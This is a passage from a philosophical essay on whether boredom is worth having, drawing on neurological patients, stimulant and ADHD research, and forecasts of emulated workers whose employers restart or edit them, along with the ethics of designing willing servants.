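These patients can keep at a task for a long time, but they don't seem to care whether it needs doing. If the ball inspector developed punding, she might keep rolling the same row of balls long after she had found the cracked ones, and resent anyone who took them away.

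It is unclear whether punders enjoy what they do. In *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026) describe an unusual obsession with objects, which sounds like fascination. They also report that punders often find the activity unrewarding and disruptive, yet become impatient, anxious or annoyed when interrupted.

The Seoul study probably over-represents patients who were fascinated by what they did. Its first question was whether they had a hobby or pastime that interested them after taking their drugs, and only those who said yes were asked the rest. Someone who took clocks apart all night without any interest in them could have said no. Missing such people would make punding look rarer and more like a hobby than it is. Scanferla and Djamshidian cite estimates that punding affects from 1.4% of Parkinson's patients in general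 to 14% of those on higher doses of levodopa.

Both descriptions might also be true of the same person. Scanferla and Djamshidian discuss a theory of addiction in which dopamine makes people want things without making them enjoy those things. Under this theory, repeated doses of a drug can strengthen the wanting while the enjoyment stays the same or fades. If the theory applies to punding, the farm worker would have felt strongly drawn to his tools but got little enjoyment from sorting them.

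In that case he might be bored. People can be bored by something they can't stop doing, such as scrolling through their phones late at night. His boredom would be a signal to do something else, but it wouldn't get him to stop. If the tools fascinated him, he would not be bored. Researchers could find out which is true by asking punders how bored they are while punding, but the published descriptions concentrate on pleasure and annoyance.

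The ten patients in Seoul also did worse than other patients at naming the ink color of words that spelled out different colors, which requires suppressing the habit of reading. Part of their trouble may therefore be difficulty stopping anything they have started, though this was one difference found across many tests. Six of them were hypersexual, so their hobbies were not their only remaining interest.

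Four of the ten began punding after an increase in ropinirole, in one case along with another drug. Ropinirole is also the drug that helped KD find a job. KD needed more drive to get out of his flat, whereas the farm worker had enough drive but it kept him at his tools. KD and the punding patients had different illnesses, and the comparison is rough, but it suggests that stronger motivation doesn't always lead to better goals.

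### Drugs that make dull work interesting

Methylphenidate, a stimulant prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), can make a dull task more interesting to people without brain damage. *Enhancement stimulants* (Ilieva and Farah, 2013) describes a study in which Volkow and colleagues gave people the drug and a mathematical task. Participants rated the task as more interesting when they had taken the drug. Their brains also released disproportionately more dopamine in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, when the drug and the task were combined than when either was missing. So the drug seems to have made the task itself more appealing, not just improved people's mood.

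Students who take stimulants to study report much the same. One told an interviewer, "You're interested in what you're doing even if it's boring." Ilieva and Farah asked 40 students without ADHD who had used stimulants, ten of them only once, to rate the effects on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no effect. The average ratings were 6.3 for attention, 6.2 for motivation and 5.4 for enjoyment of the task. But when Ilieva, Farah and their colleagues tested a stimulant against a placebo, they found no effect on memory, creativity, intelligence or several other abilities. The students may have been doing more work because they minded it less. Some may also have felt an effect because they expected one.

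A student with an exam on Friday may be glad of this. But if a drug makes her interested in whatever is in front of her, her interest is a less reliable guide to whether it is worth reading, and she might spend all night on the wrong chapter. In another experiment that Ilieva and Farah describe, amphetamine made people enjoy pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures more. Ilieva and Farah also cite a review suggesting that stimulants may impair performance on tasks that need flexibility and planning. Less selective interest could be one reason. These studies did not test whether people on stimulants stay too long at one thing when something better is available.

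People with ADHD, by contrast, tend to be more prone to boredom than others. Muris, Otgaar and Donkers (2026), in *The Boredom-ADHD Nexus*, combined 18 studies of 22,365 people and found a correlation of 0.40 between ADHD and boredom. They estimate that about 70% of people with ADHD or strong symptoms of it would fall in the high-boredom range, compared with 30% of others. The studies varied a great deal, and most used questionnaires in which people described both their symptoms and their boredom.

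One of these studies followed 30 children and teenagers with ADHD. They were less prone to boredom after three months on methylphenidate, and their boredom returned after they stopped taking it. Their other symptoms also improved during treatment and worsened after it ended. The group was small, and the pattern could partly reflect what the children and their parents expected.

If the drug did reduce their boredom, it may have done so by helping them concentrate on lessons that used to bore them. They would then have lost nothing, because the reason for their boredom had gone. Or it may have made them content with bad lessons. Muris and colleagues suggest that boredom in ADHD can be a sign of a poor fit between a person and a school or job that offers little novelty or freedom. If so, a child who stops being bored might stay in a class that doesn't suit her.

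A boredom questionnaire can't show whether the drug removed the children's boredom without the loss that defenders of boredom fear. It would help to know how much the children learned, and whether they still chose something more interesting when a teacher offered it. If they learned more and chose as well as before, the drug would have removed their boredom without that loss.

### Healthy people who are rarely bored

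The best evidence that low boredom can be harmless comes from people who are simply seldom bored. Muris and colleagues cite a survey of 170 college students, who reported being bored about once a day on average. Some were bored as often as ten times a day, but 17 said they were never bored. These 17 had got into college and were presumably choosing courses and making friends, whereas the professor could do much less after his strokes.

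People who get bored easily do worse in many ways, so people who don't must do better on average. But these averages are weak evidence about people who are never bored. There are so few of them that the correlations would hardly change if they did slightly worse than people who are bored once a week. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to follow people with very low boredom scores for years and see what opportunities they missed.

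Someone who is never bored may still be capable of boredom, just as a careful cook who goes years without burning herself can still feel pain. Some of the 17 students may have been busy all day with things they liked. Others may have found something better to do at the first hint of boredom, as Danckert and colleagues suspect. Boredom would prompt this second group to change activities so quickly that they barely noticed it, and an employer who removed their capacity for it might harm them.

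Others may be more like the woman who wrapped light bulbs, and find interest in work that would bore most people. Researchers could separate these groups by giving them all a monotonous task, such as copying numbers for several hours, with a better one available in the next room. Some would presumably get bored and leave. If others stayed cheerful but still checked the next room and moved when it was worth moving, they would show that a person can explore well with very little boredom. If they stayed cheerful and never checked, their contentment would have kept them from finding the better task.

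### Noticing without acting

These groups differ in what they put up with, what they go after and what escapes their attention.

| Group | Tolerates | Pursues | Fails to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-activation deficit | Idle days, hunger, sunburn | Almost nothing without a prompt | Often little, though the professor seemed unaware how odd his silence was |
| KD before treatment | Days spent waiting at home | Very little | Apparently, how well a timely guess paid |
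| Frontotemporal dementia | Sitting still among favorite things | Objects in the room, after a delay | Often, their own condition |
| Punding | Hours of repetition | One purposeless activity | Often, the harm to themselves and their families |
| Healthy students on stimulants | Dull study | The task in front of them | Unknown |
| Healthy people who are rarely bored | Perhaps more monotony than most | Ordinary goals | Nothing that these studies show |

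Elpidorou thinks boredom both informs people and pushes them to act. The patients with auto-activation deficit still had much of the information they needed, but it did not move them to act. Mr M knew that he was drowning and how to save himself, and the young woman reportedly felt the sun. The businessman found his own idleness surprising. KD was aware that he had changed but showed little concern about it.

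This is a problem for the idea that the inspector could replace her boredom with a diary note, because something has to make a person act on what she knows. A note to visit the packing room would have done little for the professor unless someone read it to him and walked him to the door.

These cases don't show that boredom has to make the connection, or that the connection has to be unpleasant. The patients also no longer acted on hunger or danger, so their wider loss of drive explains their idleness better than the loss of boredom alone. A word from a son or the sight of a daughter could get them moving for a while. KD's treatment apparently made rewards more attractive to him, and there is no sign that he first had to become miserable at home. An inspector who lost her boredom but kept her curiosity, her ambitions and her fear of poverty would still have plenty of motives to act.

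People who pund have a different problem. Many don't see that anything is wrong, and their relatives are often the first to notice. More drive would not help them, because they already have enough to sort tools for hours. They lack whatever makes most people stop, which could be boredom or the ability to interrupt a habit. Losing either one might lead to the same behavior.

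## Emulated workers made to endure endless repetition

No known patient has lost only the capacity for boredom, but an employer who could copy, edit and restart emulated minds might be able to create such a worker. Robin Hanson forecasts an economy that depends on emulated workers, Carl Shulman describes how an employer could get far more work out of them than out of people, and Nick Bostrom asks whether they would enjoy the work. All three say little about boredom, although much of the work they describe consists of short tasks repeated endlessly.

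### What the forecasts say

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) supposes that companies can copy emulations as often as they like. Because copies are cheap, wages fall to little more than the cost of the hardware. Short-lived copies called spurs do most of the work. A spur starts when the working day does, does a task that often takes about an hour, and ends or retires before the day is over. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but spurs give up the chance to learn from their tasks.

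In a talk about the book, also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last twenty years. In fact, a thousand copies of him start work each day, each does a two-hour job, and only one goes on to the next day. By Hanson's reckoning, the plumber works more than 99% of the time but remembers a life of leisure. In an interview, *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), Hanson says "I'm not advocating for this world", and he presents it as what would probably happen if nobody tried to prevent it.

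Hanson's reason for keeping tasks short is fatigue. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* quotes him as saying that mental performance falls about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers about 1% per minute of rest. A bored worker might need a different schedule from a tired one.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, lists "boredom with repetitive tasks" among the reasons why people sometimes work much worse than they can. An employer could save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when she worked best. For each short task, the employer could start a copy from that moment and delete it when the task was done. If the task needed preparation, one copy could prepare, and the employer could save her state again afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour.

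*Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a section of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), discusses how such workers would feel, though it doesn't mention boredom. Bostrom expects that their owners could adjust their mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and would choose the most productive mood. If that was joyful eagerness, the workers might have very pleasant lives, especially since a virtual mountain palace would cost little. But it might be "a sullen or anxious fixation" on getting the job done without mistakes, because cheerful people may be more prone to creative leaps that most employers don't want. Bostrom says we don't know which mood it would be. The sullen worker might be too intent on her task to be bored, so removing boredom would not guarantee a good life.

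In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom had already imagined a bleak version of this future, where competition favors workers who do nothing but drab, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. Even if the workers were conscious, he thought, their world would have lost most of what gives life value.

Nobody can emulate a human brain yet. In his talk, Hanson says the computers, brain scans and models of brain cells needed to do it are not good enough. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

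Hanson also expected emulations to arrive when other artificial intelligence was less than halfway to human ability, which now looks unlikely, so employers may never need an emulated ball inspector. She is still a useful case because an employer could try to remove her boredom while leaving most of a human mind in place.

### Choosing, altering and restarting

The employer could emulate someone who doesn't mind repetition. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of the few hundred most productive people, and he thinks they would be workaholics who liked their work. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) expects people to pick robot-like humans to emulate. A suitable person might not be hard to find, since a tenth of the students in one survey said they were never bored, and Münsterberg found his bulb wrapper by asking around in factories.

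The bulb wrapper had been at her job for only twelve years, and nobody knows how she would have felt after a hundred. Hanson thinks that minds get less flexible with age, and that an emulation would therefore have to retire after perhaps a century of experience. An employer who wanted to keep an emulation working longer would have to go back to an earlier copy.

An employer could instead alter an emulation to prevent boredom. *In Praise of Boredom*, a paper on organizations that shares its title with Yudkowsky's essay, says that managers usually treat boredom as a disorder and try to prevent it by redesigning jobs or workers. Editing a mind would go much further. In his talk, Hanson assumes nobody knows how to edit emulations, but his book allows for a limited set of useful "tweaks". Shulman thinks an employer could change the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or different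 genes. He expects most such changes to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, but the employer could test them on many copies, delete the failures and keep the few that raised output.

Alexander imagines an emulation who starts to wonder about philosophy while drafting contracts, and whose employer responds by raising her dose of a stimulant. A stimulant that acted on only one part of a mind, with no body to harm, would have few of the drawbacks that limit stimulants now. Alexander fears that such workers would be unable to let their minds drift, and that an employer who also controlled their reward centers could make them want only the task in front of them, leaving them much like Richard Taylor's contented Sisyphus.

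A test that measured only output might not distinguish a worker who had lost her boredom from one who had lost nearly everything else. An inspector with auto-activation deficit would fail because she would stop after each row of balls, but one who was punding might well pass if she happened to fixate on the right balls.

The employer could also leave the inspector as she is and restart her from a fresh copy before she gets very bored. This may be the easiest of these methods once emulation is possible, because it requires no understanding of how boredom works.

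### A two-hour shift, a million times

Suppose the employer saves the inspector's state at eight one morning, when she is trained, rested and ready to start. A copy inspects balls for two hours and stops, and the employer starts another from the same state. After a million runs, the copies have worked a total of two million hours, or about 228 years. Yet no copy has been bored for more than two hours, and none remembers the other copies' shifts. If the employer has enough hardware to run all the copies at once, the work takes only two hours.

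This can still involve a lot of boredom. If each copy is interested for the first hour and bored for the second, the copies are bored for a million hours in total, or 114 years. Nobody remembers the boredom, but it can still be unpleasant while it lasts. On the same assumption, the employer could avoid all of it by restarting the inspector every hour.

It is debatable whether this happens to one person or to a million. Hanson compares a short-lived copy to someone who, at the start of a party, takes a drug that will stop her from remembering it. Towards the end, she could think that she is about to die, or that she will be the same person tomorrow but won't remember tonight. He predicts that emulations will take the second view because a competitive world will favor those who do, whether or not that view is correct. The choice between these views affects how bad it is to end a copy, but the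 total boredom is a million hours whether a million people are bored for an hour each or one person is bored for 114 years and forgets it.

An employer who cares only about output may not choose the shift that avoids boredom. By Hanson's figures, an inspector performs 12% worse by the end of two hours, an average loss of 6% over the shift. Shorter shifts reduce the loss from fatigue, but each new copy has to find her place and get used to the work. If that takes five minutes, the losses are roughly as follows.

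| Length of shift | Lost to settling in | Lost to fatigue | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 16.7% | 1.5% | 18.2% |
| 1 hour | 8.3% | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| 100 minutes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 hours | 4.2% | 6.0% | 10.2% |
| 4 hours | 2.1% | 12.0% | 14.1% |

A 100-minute shift produces the most output, even if each copy is bored for the last 40 minutes. If settling in took one minute, the best shift would be about 45 minutes, and the employer would spare the copies their boredom without intending to.

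An ordinary worker who took a ten-minute break after every 100 minutes would lose about 14%, so restarting the copies gains surprisingly little during the working day. Much more of the gain comes from having the copies work through evenings, nights and weekends.

The saved state matters as much as the length of the shift. If the employer saves the inspector after her first hour of practice, every copy will be a novice who misses cracks. If he waits until she has handled balls for a month, every copy may start the day already sick of them. Shulman's advice to look for the moment of peak performance would help, but she may be most accurate after she has started to get bored.

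A copy could also work out what is going on. She doesn't remember the earlier shifts, but she knows she is an emulation and may know how her employer uses emulations. When someone asked Hanson whether the plumbers would notice, he said they would be fooling themselves, and would know the truth if you asked them. An inspector who realized she was probably in the middle of a million identical shifts might find this more depressing than inspecting the balls.

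In the mathematical view, though, she should hardly be bored, because she has only two hours left, like the inspector who retires on Friday. If she still gets bored, her boredom doesn't signal anything she herself could gain by leaving, so the case for sparing her the boredom is unusually strong.

### Better attention and shared exploration

The simplest argument for workers who don't get bored is that boredom would be unpleasant over 228 years. Employers have another reason, since boredom may reduce output. The Freakonomics podcast episode *Am I Boring You?* discusses British concern about factory conditions around the time of the First World War. Rupert (2020), in *Boredom begets boredom*, recalls a podcast about a British board set up in that period to study tired factory workers, and quotes Amanda Markey's summary that boredom limited production more than fatigue did. This is a second-hand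 report of old research, but it agrees with Shulman's guess that boredom reduces output a good deal.

Monotonous watching is also hard to do well. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one a second, for two hours, and report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. If ball inspection is similar, an employer who restarts the inspector every half-hour instead of every two hours would cut her misses from nearly a quarter to about 15%. She would also spend more time settling in, so he would have to weigh missed cracks against slower work.

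Boredom may not cause most of these lapses. The coupon workers who found their job more boring made only slightly more errors, and lapses of attention seem to cause boredom as well as result from it. An altered inspector might therefore miss nearly as many cracks as before and no longer be bothered by it. A fresh copy doesn't have this problem, because restarting restores her attention along with her mood. A person chosen for the work might avoid it too, if her interest keeps her attention on the balls.

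If somebody has to look for better work, as defenders of boredom will reply, a manager, rather than the inspector, could do it on everyone's behalf. Hanson expects managers to run faster than most emulations and to supervise more workers than human managers can.

In the packing room example, an inspector who checked the room after two days could expect to gain 0.75 but gave up 1. Suppose a thousand copies of her work at identical benches, and the manager sends one to look. She still gives up 1, but if packing is better, all thousand can move, so the expected gain is 750. The search is worthwhile for the group even though it would be wasteful for each worker on her own, and no one has to be bored first. This assumes that the packing room has space for everyone and that what suits the scout suits the rest, which is more likely for copies than for a thousand different people.

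Training offers another way to separate exploring from working. Shulman suggests that an employer could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods and use the best performers as the model for the next generation. Hanson similarly expects employers to want trainees who vary a lot and workers who vary little. The workers exploit what the trainees find by exploring. Taylor had to persuade a few dozen women to change how they worked and could never compare the same woman trained in two ways, but an employer of emulations could make that kind of comparison a thousand times.

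### What the managers would not see

A manager tends to explore what he has some reason to measure, so he can miss a problem that a bored worker might find. Suppose another department installs a machine that rechecks every ball, making the inspectors' work pointless. The manager's figures would still look excellent, because they cover only how many balls the inspectors check and how many cracks they miss. A bored inspector might wander down the corridor, see the machine and ask why her work is still needed. She couldn't infer from boredom alone that the work was pointless, but boredom would give her a reason to look beyond it.

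The altered inspector is the least likely to ask, if her employer has fixed her interest on the balls. The bulb wrapper might ask, because she can still be curious about other things, though she has less reason to leave her bench than a bored colleague has. A fresh copy may be quite restless by the second hour, but she has little time to find the machine, and the next copy won't remember what she saw.

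Managers overlook boredom even when workers tell them about it. The management blog Rands in Repose describes people who mention halfway through a meeting that they don't know what to do next, while their manager is worrying about the next meeting. The writer could later identify when people he was sorry to lose had stopped finding their work interesting, and he had ignored it at the time. Their departures forced him to think about it, but an employer whose workers never want to leave doesn't get that second warning.

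The loss of better methods is easier to quantify. Suppose one copy in 10,000 thinks of a way to inspect balls twice as fast, halfway through her two-hour shift. In a million shifts, a hundred copies will have the idea. If nobody records it, each of them does one extra hour's worth of work before the idea is lost, for a total gain of 100 hours. If the shifts run one after another and the first copy to have the idea reports it after 10,000 shifts, the employer can teach it to every later copy. The remaining 990,000 shifts then produce an extra 1.98 million hours' worth of work.

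Hanson also objects, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that relying on brief copies of a single emulation could lead to "greatly reduced innovation". Workers who stay with different tasks adapt to them, and what they learn may be hard to combine in one mind. The copy who is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist.

Shulman's method partly meets this objection, because the employer can save a copy who has learned something useful and start the next ones from her. He could also ask each copy to write down any good ideas before she stops. But he has to know which copies are worth saving, and a new idea often slows work at first. If he judges the copies by what they produce in two hours, he will tend to delete the one who spent her shift trying something out. An idea that takes a month to develop will never get started unless he lets some copies run longer.

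Restarting also freezes what the inspector believes about her alternatives. If her employer saves her state two days after her last visit to the packing room, every copy will think only two days have passed and will stay where she is. She could correct this by looking at a calendar, but she won't feel the restlessness that builds up over weeks in the same job, and for most people that may be a better prompt.

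If every inspector is a copy of the same person, they all share her mistakes. Among a thousand different inspectors, a few will probably be restless enough to try packing, even if most are sure it is worthless. If the thousand are copies of someone who is sure of this, they may all stay put, and a manager copied from her would not send anyone to try it. Hanson (1994) accepted in *If Uploads Come First* that a large family of copies might lack the diversity of thought that creative work needs, but he thought standardized workers might have advantages in other trades, such as contract law. Ball inspection looks like one of those trades, but only while the job stays the same.

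None of this requires all the workers to be bored. An employer could keep a few inspectors who were capable of boredom, let them run for months, and listen to their complaints. That might protect his output very well, but it would protect the other workers' interests only if he acted on complaints even when doing so cost him money.

### Whether it is wrong to make a willing worker

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, raises a similar question about robots. He asks whether it could be right to use artificial creatures about as intelligent as people for unpaid labor. Most of the few philosophers who had considered this thought it would be a new form of slavery. Petersen disagrees, and even defends designing robots that want to serve human ends.

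This view is appealing because a robot that wants above all to do laundry has no other life that the laundry keeps it from, unlike a slave, whose owner prevents her from living a life of her own. The usual objection is that the same reasoning would make it fine to engineer human beings to be eager servants. Petersen replies that few ethical theories can easily explain why even that would be wrong, and that their explanations fail for robots.

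An altered inspector is a harder case for Hanson than a robot. Before the alteration, she was bored with steel balls and wanted to do something else. Her employer removed her other wishes rather than creating a mind without them. Hanson might say that she agreed to it. One commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, expected poor emulations to accept extensive changes to their minds with minimal assurances if the alternative was starvation. Hanson replied there that a low wage is not like slavery. He is right that they differ, but someone who agrees to lose her ambitions so that she can afford to exist has not made much of a choice.

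Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, object to such an arrangement even when the worker didn't exist beforehand. They think AI systems with minds comparable to ours should be free to explore values other than those their makers might impose. They especially worry that people will build such systems to want to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. On this view, a worker's enthusiasm can't justify the arrangement if her maker installed that enthusiasm and left her no way to question it.

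A fresh copy hasn't had her values changed, but she has no time to explore other values. Shulman counts this as an advantage for the employer, since a copy who stops after a short time can't drift from her original loyalties. He also points out that people can have their own reasons to accept a short life. A soldier who would die for her country might do so many times over if other copies could carry on her projects. An inspector is unlikely to care that much about ball bearings, but she might still accept short shifts for the sake of a copy who goes home each evening, as the plumber's copies do.

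Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. A being has moral status, roughly, if its interests matter for its own sake, and an emulation that can be bored or happy presumably has it. If Bales is right, his argument also counts against altering the inspector to love her work, since her employer would have chosen her deepest wants to suit himself.

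It is less clear that he would have to object to the bulb wrapper. She came to like her work without an employer designing her to, and copying her doesn't change that. Someone could still object to the attitude of an employer who searched through eight billion people for the one least likely to complain. But this is a criticism of the employer, and she might reasonably ask why it should prevent her from having more of a life she enjoys.

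These objections may not settle what the law should be. *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* accepts that there may be good reasons to think it wrong to build artificial servants, but argues that the law should allow it, because this kind of wrong does not justify making it a crime. A law could also regulate emulated work without banning it, for example by limiting how long an employer may run a worker before letting her compare her job with others. Shulman doubts that such rules would last without strong coordination between countries, because a country that abandoned them could grow much faster than the rest.

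### A harm, or only the evidence of one

Whether it is good for the inspector to lose her boredom depends on why she is bored, just as whether it is good to stop a pain depends on its cause. Painkillers don't heal a sprained ankle, and a hiker who takes them may keep walking and make the injury worse. But if a pain no longer has anything to do with an injury, stopping it solves the whole problem.

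If an emulated worker has already tried the other jobs and likes none of them better, boredom is most of what is wrong with her day, and her employer would be doing her a favor by removing it without damaging the rest of her mind. Removing boredom could also be a favor to a fresh copy who will stop in two hours regardless of what she learns.

If packing would suit her better, she is worse off staying at the bench whether or not she is bored, and without boredom she is less likely to find that out. Choosing the bulb wrapper avoids this loss only if the bench is the better job for her, and she might be content there even if she would have been happier as a carpenter.

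The restarted inspector is harder to judge, because each copy has only a dull morning and may not lose much. But the same hardware could have run her at normal speed through three lives of 76 years, with friends, changes of career and time to get good at something. If the copies are all stages of one person, she has lived 228 years and seen almost nothing. If they are a million different people, each has lost only a morning at the bench, apart from the future she might have had if her employer had let her continue. None of the copies could have detected the repetition through boredom, because it would have felt the same on the first run as on the last.

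The employer could learn more by letting one copy continue for a year. She would remember every shift and be free to visit the packing room, and at the end he could ask her whether the others should go on. If she still liked working at the bench, he would have some reason to think that the others' shorter shifts spared them nothing worse than tedium. If she had left in the first month, the others' good mood would be poor evidence that the arrangement was good for them.

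The employer might prefer not to ask the workers, since he is paying for the balls they make. Bostrom thinks it would be valuable for someone to be able to step in if an economy of emulations turned out badly. That person would need to hear from workers who had done the work long enough to know what was wrong with it.
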